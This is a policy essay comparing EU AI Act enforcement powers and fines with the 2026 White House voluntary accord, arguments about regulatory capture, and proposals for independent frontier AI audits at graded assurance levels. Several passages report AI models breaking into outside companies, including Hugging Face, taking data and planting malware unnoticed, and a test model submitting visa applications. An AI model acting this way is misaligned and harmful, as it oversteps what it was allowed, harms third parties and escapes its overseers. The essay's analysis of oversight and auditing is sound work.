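Suppose a model on sale in Europe turns out to give effective help with attacks on power grids, although its developer told the AI Office that this risk was low. The case could begin with the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), and the experts must give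 their reasons. The Commission can then use its other powers, but an alert does not oblige it to.

Next, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the documents that the developer had to write under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers. The panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request when the panel needs the information for its own work. In the power-grid case, the documents should show whether the developer tested for the danger, and what it found.

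If documents are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, contains the detailed rules and keeps the draft's strong access rights, which can extend to the same access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for their tests.

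The Commission can set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the connection, and the developer must not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute had no comparable right when it tested Astra.

To protect the experts' independence, the implementing regulation also requires the Commission to consider any ownership, management or staff a candidate shares with a developer, and any contracts the candidate has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties count against a candidate but do not automatically rule one out. That may be unavoidable, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for a frontier developer.

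Article 93 deals with what happens when the Commission finds a problem. It can request that a developer:

- take steps to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"; or
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

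The Act uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. A developer can also offer its own commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and then close the case.

The Commission's power to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 of the Act but omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If a developer neglects those duties, the Commission can still fine it, evaluate the model and demand safeguards, or restrict sales where necessary. A legislature copying the Act could easily extend the power to Article 55.

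Investigations take time, so the implementing regulation adds an emergency power. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block a release, and this is the closest European equivalent. Because the emergency power appears in the implementing regulation and not in Article 93, a developer might argue in court that the Commission has gone beyond the Act.

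Finally, the Commission can fine a developer under Article 101 that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. It first sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but its investigative steps restart that period, usually up to a limit of ten years.

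### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million.

| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €200 million | €20 billion |
| 3% of turnover | €6 million | €600 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
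| **Maximum fine** | **€15 million** | **€600 million** |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 7.5% | 3% |

These are maximum fines, and the Commission has to keep each one proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. Christoph also describes a lower maximum, of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 contains no such tier. For the larger firm in the table, the maximum for refusing is therefore €600 million rather than €200 million, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to hide damaging test results.

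Turnover is a poor guide to the power of a young AI company. A start-up that spent €2 billion of investors' money on training and earned €100 million from customers would face a maximum fine of only €15 million. A company whose sales triple in a year also benefits, because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover.

Even for a large firm, a fine of 3% of sales may not be enough to deter a race. In the earlier example of two competing developers, racing was worth $3 billion more than caution. A firm that raced alone had $16 billion in sales, so the maximum fine would be $480 million, less than a sixth of what it gained. The firm would race even if it expected to pay that. On these numbers, the power to restrict or withdraw a model would deter the firm more than the fine. If Europe accounted for a fifth of its sales, losing a year of them would cost it $3.2 billion.

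### The argument for a law

Defenders of the European approach can point out that the Act binds every developer selling in Europe, whereas a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, and only for as long as the company keeps it. Meta refused to sign the Code, but it must still meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. This answers much of the executives' worry about competition, because a careful company knows that its rivals must run the same kinds of tests.

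The Act covers only developers that sell in Europe, and even they could keep their newest models out of Europe while using them elsewhere. Staying out of such a large market is expensive, but a company that expects its next model to transform the world economy might accept the lost revenue. The Act can make it expensive to sell a dangerous model in Europe, but it cannot protect Europeans from a model that runs in another country.

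A public authority can also compel evidence, which neither a critic nor an invited auditor can do. The Commission can ask for test results that a developer chose not to publish, and punish a misleading answer. This power may be useful even when the Commission rarely uses it, since a company has a reason to record its test results honestly if it knows an official might later read them.

Christoph also sees central enforcement as a strength. Under the EU's data protection law, 27 national authorities share the work, and critics have accused some of them of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently. By contrast, only the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models, so a company cannot look for a lenient country. But enforcement then depends on one office, and a small team could struggle to check the evidence it has the right to demand. Christoph judges the AI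 Office seriously short of resources, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The law may also help people inside the companies. If the only rule is the company's own, a researcher who asks for two more weeks of testing is asking for a favour. Under Article 55, the researcher can argue that a launch without the tests would break the law and risk a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to support the request. The Code strengthens this position by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for risk, provide adequate resources and protect whistleblowers. The requirement to keep safety records for ten years means that a manager who overrules a written warning may later have to explain why.

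This argument is plausible, but so far it rests on how companies ought to respond rather than on evidence of how they do. Lawyers worried about a future investigation might instead tell researchers to put less in writing, or to run only the tests the Code requires. Much depends on whether the AI Office treats a candid report of a problem as a sign of good practice or as grounds for a fine.

### What Amodei wants and what Europe already has

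The table compares Amodei's proposals to Congress, from June to November 2026, with the EU's rules.

| Amodei's request | EU law | Already in Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and test results that the public can read | Full versions go to the AI Office; public summaries only when necessary | Partly |
| An independent evaluation | Required by the Code, with two exceptions; Article 55 does not require an outsider | Partly |
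| Strong security against outsiders and insiders | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure; the Code covers insiders | Yes |
| Disclosure of serious incidents | Reports to the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes, to regulators |
| Government power to block a release | Restriction, withdrawal and recall, plus interim measures | Yes |
| Government power to block training and internal use | No express power | **No** |
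| Penalties that depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; no fixed increase for repeated violations | Partly |
| Evaluators embedded in every frontier company | Employee-level access for a particular evaluation, with no permanent presence | **No** |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | Nothing comparable | **No** |
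| Safety improvements that keep pace with capability | A duty to reduce systemic risk, but no limit on pace | **No** |
| Permission for rivals to coordinate on safety | No exemption from competition law in these rules | **No** |

Europe already has most of what Amodei called for in June. Unlike his proposed framework, the EU's rules have no revenue or spending test to exempt smaller companies. They also require things his framework does not, including a copyright policy and a summary of training data, because the EU aims to protect fundamental rights and the internal market as well as prevent catastrophes.

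EU law lacks most of the proposals from September and November, including embedded evaluators. As Constantin describes them, these evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would be free to publish what they find. The Commission's experts could get equally deep access, but only for a particular evaluation, and they must keep business secrets confidential. An embedded evaluator might notice a problem that nobody had thought to investigate, whereas the Commission generally needs a reason to look, such as inadequate documents or an alert from the panel.

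The two lists of dangers also differ, in that the Code includes harmful manipulation and Amodei's framework has automated AI research in its place, which is the main reason for wanting a speed limit. The European rules require a developer to consider how its model could go wrong during development and to report serious incidents, but they don't stop it from using that model to build a stronger one the next day.

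Models still in internal testing, like those that broke into Hugging Face, are even harder to regulate, because the Act's definition leaves out research models. If a developer later sells such a model, Article 55 covers the risks from its development, but by then the harm may already have happened. A company could also keep its most capable model for its own research and sell only weaker ones. The Commission's reading of internal use might bring the more capable model under the Act if the research were essential to a service the company sells. That would be hard to argue quickly, and the kind of speed limit Amodei proposes would apply without anyone having to argue it.

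## The case for voluntary commitments, and the charge that regulation serves large firms

Many people in the industry and the US government think Europe's rules already go too far. At the G20 innovation summit in North Carolina in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked what foreign governments should and should not do. Elon Musk answered that they need an environment "relatively free of regulation", in which new things are legal by default. He said that things in the EU are "generally default illegal" and that this slows new technology. Other industry leaders at the summit also criticised the European approach, according to Axios' *EU tech chief*.

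Musk's complaint misdescribes the rules for general-purpose models. A developer doesn't need a licence to sell a model in Europe. It has to keep documents, test its most capable models and report incidents, and the Commission can intervene if it suspects a problem. The complaint makes more sense if it is about uncertainty, since a company that cannot tell whether its tests will satisfy the AI Office may delay a launch even though nobody has forbidden it.

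### Four objections to European-style rules

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump made this point at the White House in September, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". If legislators misjudge the danger, companies may have to spend years testing for the wrong thing, whereas an engineer who spots a new problem can change the tests within days. Anthropic gave a similar reason for preferring transparency laws in 2023 and 2024. But officials' ignorance is also a reason to make companies disclose what they know. And on the day Trump described this difficulty, he signed an agreement that relies on outside auditors to examine the models.

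Another objection to regulation is that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to keep up. Illia Polosukhin, a former Google researcher who co-founded the blockchain company NEAR Protocol, raised it at a Paris conference in 2025. He thought government rules were "probably not the right instrument" for making AI safe, and recommended technical protections such as encryption instead. At the same event, Paddy Srinivasan, chief executive of the cloud company DigitalOcean, wanted governments to wait three to five years before cracking down. *As EU cracks down on AI* (Jones, 2025) quotes both, neither of whom runs a frontier developer.

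The AI Act's history supports this objection better than anything said in Paris. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, but the Commission could not enforce it until more than five years after the proposal. The US Congress has been no quicker. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House's own AI task force, Duball reports.

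Still, waiting could bring rules too late, just as legislating slowly could. Srinivasan's timetable would postpone strict rules until between 2028 and 2030, but Amodei warned in September 2026 of a catastrophe within six to twelve months. The Act reduces some of the delay by leaving technical detail to the Code of Practice and allowing the Commission to change the compute threshold.

Opponents of regulation also fear losing to China. Trump describes AI as a race with no "second place" and has promised never to "stifle" it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A law that slowed only careful countries could hand the lead to a less careful one. Slower progress would also postpone the benefits of AI at home. "The future is something to be built, not awaited," said Kratsios (2026) in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios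 at the India AI Impact Summit*.

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. A rule that delayed American companies by two months would leave them seven months ahead if they had been leading by nine, but behind if they had been leading by one. Trump says the United States is "leading by a lot". If he is right, the country can be somewhat cautious without losing its lead, and the argument from competition is weaker than it would be in a closer race.

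Finally, existing law already covers many of the harms. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios favours regulating AI sector by sector, which would leave medical AI, for instance, to existing medical regulators. Trump pointed to the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with deliberate misuse. Companies can also be sued. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco under a California law against computer intrusion.

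Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, accepts part of this. She told Axios that American safeguards often come through court cases and address "very similar concerns" to Europe's. But the lawsuit against OpenAI also shows the limits of older law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on California's new Transparency in Frontier AI Act to argue that a company cannot excuse itself by saying its model acted autonomously. Anthropic told prospective investors that it was unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots. Courts also usually act after the damage is done, and if the damage is large enough, no company could pay for it.

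### Why Meta refused the Code of Practice

Meta made the best-known corporate protest against the European rules. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn that the company would not sign the Code because Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", and would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European businesses that build on them. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act.

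The complaint about scope has some basis, since the Code goes further than Article 55 on outside evaluation. A company that finds the Code too demanding can reasonably choose to defend its conduct under the Act alone.

The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because refusing makes the uncertainty worse by leaving Meta to persuade the Commission by other means. Meta also cannot have been objecting to outside scrutiny as such, because fourteen months later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a pledge at the White House to hire an external auditor, though breaking that pledge carries no fine.

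### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The pledge was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. Since xAI is now part of SpaceX, later government statements list SpaceX instead. None of the six was from Microsoft or Amazon.

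Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. They should also stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
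2. **An internal team** checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, with separate groups to take risks, check them and audit the checkers.

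The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December, the companies and the administration agreed on the ones listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. A board committee should also meet by then to review compliance, although the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" for this.

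Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has not begun.

The accord's main advantage is speed. Its first deadline falls 93 days after the signing, compared with more than five years for the European rules. It also calls for controls during both training and deployment, whereas the AI Act mostly misses the training stage because it leaves out research models that are not yet on the market. The accord includes Meta, which had refused Europe's Code altogether.

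Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as the start of a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

It is less clear how much the accord will change what the companies do. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to. The signatories disagree on whether the accord is enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also described it as a start. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations"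 over time.

### What happens to a company that does not comply

The accord states no consequences, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump calls it "morally binding".

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees it. In October its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents to the government. The task force has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss new laws or rules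 at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what the warning means in practice.

Trump offered another answer when he told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In the earlier example of two firms tempted to race, mutual policing could work only if each firm could see what the other was doing. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may help, but a rival would not learn that a company had ignored its auditor unless somebody published or leaked the report.

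A company that breaks a voluntary commitment runs some risks, but only if outsiders find out. Customers and recruits may leave, and investors or consumer-protection authorities might argue that the company misled people.

Informal pressure can be stronger than the word "voluntary" implies. The Trump administration has a separate framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, which may give officials access for up to 30 days. Sam Altman confirmed to Axios that the government had reviewed Astra. He called the process voluntary but added that "we of course did it."

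An arrangement like this can start quickly and catch real problems. But the White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model must meet or whether officials treat every company alike. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also hesitate to complain. Under the European rules, a developer can at least read what is required of it and challenge a fine in court.

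### Fixed costs and regulatory capture

Sacks's main objection to binding law is that it would protect the companies now asking for it. Economists have made this argument about other industries for decades. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors.

When Amodei published his five principles in November, Sacks called audits, risk assessments and the rest "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. VandeHei and Allen report that he said the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are adopting. These are separate problems, because a cost can be fixed per company or per model.

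In a hypothetical example, a large firm sells $20 billion of AI services a year and releases three models, while a small firm sells $50 million and builds 40 custom models for business customers. Complying with a law costs each firm $5 million a year for a safety framework, lawyers and an annual audit, plus $1 million to evaluate each model.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $20 billion | $50 million |
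| Cost per company | $5 million | $5 million |
| Models released | 3 | 40 |
| Cost of evaluating them | $3 million | $40 million |
| **Total** | **$8 million** | **$45 million** |
| **Share of sales** | **0.04%** | **90%** |

The small firm would have to close, and cheaper evaluations might not save it. At $20,000 each, they would still cost the firm $5.8 million, or nearly 12% of its sales, which is more than many businesses earn in profit.

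But the large firm does not necessarily gain from this. If it keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales and wins a fifth of the small firm's customers, it earns another $4 million, half of what the law costs it. It comes out ahead only if the law removes more than two such competitors, or stops one that would have grown into a serious rival. Large firms gain most from regulatory capture when small firms compete directly with them, and a firm that customises models for accountants may be a customer of OpenAI rather than a threat to it.

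Some people who want regulation share the suspicion that it can serve large firms. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that no regulation is necessary, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah's worry is about who writes the law, which is a reason for Congress to draft its own bill rather than go without one.

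### Whether thresholds solve the problem

Anthropic's June framework addresses Sacks's charge by applying only to developers that meet thresholds of 10²⁵ training operations and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The small firm in the table falls far below both financial thresholds, so its compliance cost drops from $45 million to zero.

Its custom models would also fall below the compute threshold. Adapting a model with 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens of a customer's documents takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 200,000 times less than the threshold. For a firm that only just met the revenue test, the cost would be noticeable but affordable. With $500 million in sales and two new models a year, such a firm would pay $7 million, or 1.4% of sales.

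So the fixed-cost argument fails against this version of the proposal, at least for small firms. It is stronger against the EU's rules, which have no revenue test and place some duties on every developer of a general-purpose model.

Custom models could still pose a problem, because they often start from much larger ones. If a law counted the original training as well as the adaptation, a big software company with a large research budget could pass both tests and have to assess hundreds of minor variants. This is probably the closest case to what Sacks had in mind, since he was talking about models used inside businesses. Legislators could avoid the problem by counting only the new training or, as the EU does, by exempting most businesses that modify a model.

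Regulation could also hurt small firms that are not subject to it, and an exemption based on revenue would not help them. Many small firms build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. If a regulator blocked the release of such a model, or its developer withheld it because the legal risk was too great, these firms could not build on it and might have to buy access to a model from one of the large laboratories.

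Thresholds also have a drawback for safety. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A higher threshold protects more small businesses but leaves more of these models unexamined. Congress could base the threshold on danger rather than size, but then somebody would have to test the small models to find the dangerous ones, which would bring back the costs that Sacks objects to.

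### What the companies lobbied for

If large developers wanted regulation in order to exclude their rivals, they should have welcomed it when legislators offered it. Mostly they did not.

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. In June, Billy Perrigo of *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to make the Act less demanding. OpenAI had argued that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Accepting this argument would have moved most of the burden from the developer to its customers, many of them much smaller.

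A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, was a clearer test of the capture theory. It would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and allowed the state to sue them over serious harm. The threshold spared small developers, so if the theory were right, large ones should have supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, although Congress had no comparable law ready to pass.

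Anthropic first asked for amendments that would weaken the bill, including cuts to the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but did not formally endorse it. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

In 2025 California tried again with SB 53, a transparency law. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. That proposal would have let a voluntary European code substitute for an American law, though there is a sensible case against making companies file the same information twice.

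The companies have also disagreed over whether states should be able to make rules at all. According to Jones, Anthropic lobbied members of Congress in 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate later removed from the budget bill. Amodei's November proposals would let states go further than a federal law.

The AI industry has funded both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, campaigns for a single national framework and against candidates who support stricter state laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who donated personally. Fifteen months later, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's memo on keeping people in control of superintelligence. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public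 First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

This record fits the findings of Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, which they describe as industry steering regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Most of them feared that rules would be too lenient on large firms, which differs from Sacks's concern about strict rules harming small ones.

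The interviews also covered how companies gain influence. Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers pay attention to, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These counts show what a small group of experts considered important, not how often companies use each method. Control of information bears directly on the argument that officials know too little to regulate, because if officials depend on developers to tell them what is dangerous, a voluntary system leaves that dependence in place.

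### Whether the motive matters

A proposal can be right even if it benefits the company that makes it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in support of international limits on them, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol, agreed the following year, worked, and rejecting it because DuPont stood to profit would have been a mistake.

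A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims. Scientists outside DuPont could measure the ozone layer, but much of the evidence about unreleased AI models comes from the companies that own them. Legislators therefore have to ask whether a company might exaggerate a danger to obtain a rule or play it down to avoid one. Outside testing would make that question less important.

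Legislators can also use a firm's motives to decide which clauses to read most carefully. Anthropic has an interest that a small-firm exemption does not remove. If it already pays for audits and its large rivals do not, a law making audits compulsory would raise only its rivals' costs. By the table's figures, the increase is $8 million on sales of $20 billion, which is hardly worth a lobbying campaign. Amodei's proposed speed limit of 60 to 90 days is worth more. If Anthropic finished a model three months before a rival and both had to wait three months, Anthropic would keep its lead. The rule would slow Anthropic down, but would also protect it from a competitor that skipped the wait.

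The best evidence that a company sincerely supports regulation is its backing for a rule that would burden it more than its rivals. Consistency and support for imperfect bills that could pass also count. Anthropic does fairly well by these standards. It exempted small developers from its own proposal, defended the states' power to go further and endorsed SB 53, though it also helped to weaken SB 1047. OpenAI does worse, because it asked for strong rules in general but opposed or tried to weaken several specific ones. Meta has resisted binding rules most consistently of the three, so the charge of seeking regulation to shut out start-ups does not apply to it.

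A federal bill in 2027 would be a harder test for all of the companies. The important evidence would be the amendments each one requests in private, especially on penalties, exemptions and the power to block a model. In Europe, journalists learned what OpenAI had asked for by requesting the documents from the Commission. Congress is not subject to the US Freedom of Information Act, so the public would see the requests only if legislators or the companies published them.

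## The case for independent auditors and critics

Outside testing would make the public less dependent on what companies choose to reveal. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. The models had reached the internet because a contractor had set up a test incorrectly. They took data from one company and left malicious software at another, and nobody noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies decided to announce them.

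Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman both have a stake in the argument. Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the best-known scheme for private AI regulators, and Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes it. They also overstate their case a little, since Hugging Face's own security team had spotted OpenAI's models and could have gone public. The Anthropic break-ins are better evidence, because a law that makes companies report incidents doesn't help when the company has missed one, and an outsider reading the logs might have found it.

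Outsiders can judge a company without being under its control, which its own safety staff cannot do, and they may be more skilled and faster than a regulator. Brundage and colleagues add that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts, and that an auditor who visits several companies can compare them and pass on good practice. They prefer private auditors partly so that no single institution, including the government, controls all AI oversight.

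### What a frontier audit covers

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and harms that arise from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

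Auditors should examine the whole company, because they can be right about one model and still wrong about the company's risks. This can happen in several ways:

- **A riskier model exists elsewhere.** The company may keep a research version for its own staff, with wider permissions than the public product.
- **Someone changes the settings after the audit.** Giving the same model a new tool, or loosening a filter, can make it more dangerous.
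- **Safe parts combine into something unsafe.** A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to carry it out as an agent that links many small steps.
- **Security is strong in public and weak inside.** A well-protected public service is little help if thieves can copy the model's weights from an internal server.

For the same reason, auditors under the scheme examine computing hardware and management decisions as well as models. They check hardware because unexplained computing time can indicate an undisclosed model. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and its records account for 90% of their time. The remaining 10% is equivalent to the full-time use of 10,000 chips, which in the earlier example reached the AI Act's threshold in about twelve days.

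### Four levels of assurance

A two-year investigation that finds no serious problems deserves more trust than a two-week test that finds none. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; its reasoning; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
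| **2. Moderate** | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; full safety documents; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| **3. High** | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside all models; any decision or employee; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
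| **4. Very high** | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspections of hardware; unannounced visits by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

A high level of assurance means confidence in the finding, whether the finding is good or bad. An auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

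The scheme sets level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 1 audits already exist, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if investment began soon. Level 4 is meant for situations where neither side trusts the other, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

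The Anthropic break-ins show how much the level matters. An auditor at level 1, working mainly through an API, would almost certainly have missed them. An auditor at level 2 would have had to sample the right logs to find them. Only an auditor at level 3 would have had a good chance of noticing them as they happened.

For developers with billions of dollars in sales, the cost of an audit is a smaller problem than finding enough qualified people and building tools that let an auditor inspect a model's weights without any risk of leaking them.

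Audits also go out of date. A company may change a model's filters the day after an audit ends, so under the scheme, findings expire when the facts behind them change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it occurs, and use software to monitor the public service continuously.

### What other industries learned

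Many industries accepted outside checks only after people had died. The United States began requiring approval of drugs before sale after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was partly an exception. Industry leaders supported the first federal safety law, in 1926, because they thought nervous passengers would hold the business back, but much stricter standards came only after a series of accidents, including a collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

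Brundage and colleagues draw both models and warnings from aviation and financial auditing. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the American regulator had let Boeing certify too much of its own work. Financial auditors routinely examine companies' most sensitive records without leaking them, which answers AI developers' common objection that outside auditors might leak their secrets. But auditors also approved the accounts of Enron and of Wirecard, a German payments company whose missing €1.9 billion probably never existed. Auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients have a reason to overlook problems. Congress responded to Enron by creating a board to inspect auditors, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

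An accountant can ask a bank how much money a client has, and Wirecard's auditors could have caught the fraud much sooner by doing so properly. Nobody keeps an equivalent record of how dangerous an AI model is, so AI auditors have to produce much of the evidence themselves, with methods that are still changing. Penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its systems, may be a closer comparison than financial auditing because the testers look for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

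### Licensed private verifiers

An auditor needs a standard, and somebody has to set it. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "no help with biological weapons" into detailed tests. Companies have the skill, they argue, but nobody elected them to decide how much risk the public should bear. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and he and Hadfield first published the idea in 2019.

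Their solution is a market of private regulators. The government sets the outcome it wants and licenses firms that can show they know how to achieve it. Each AI developer must hire one of these firms, and may switch to another. The firms compete on cost and efficiency, and the government is supposed to stop them competing on leniency by revoking the licences of those that fail to achieve the outcome.

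To address the risk of biological weapons, an expert panel would license testing companies whose methods justify "high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The panel would keep checking these companies and raise its requirements as the science improved. Hadfield and Clark expect the guaranteed demand to attract investment in better testing tools, which they think government engineers have little incentive to invent.

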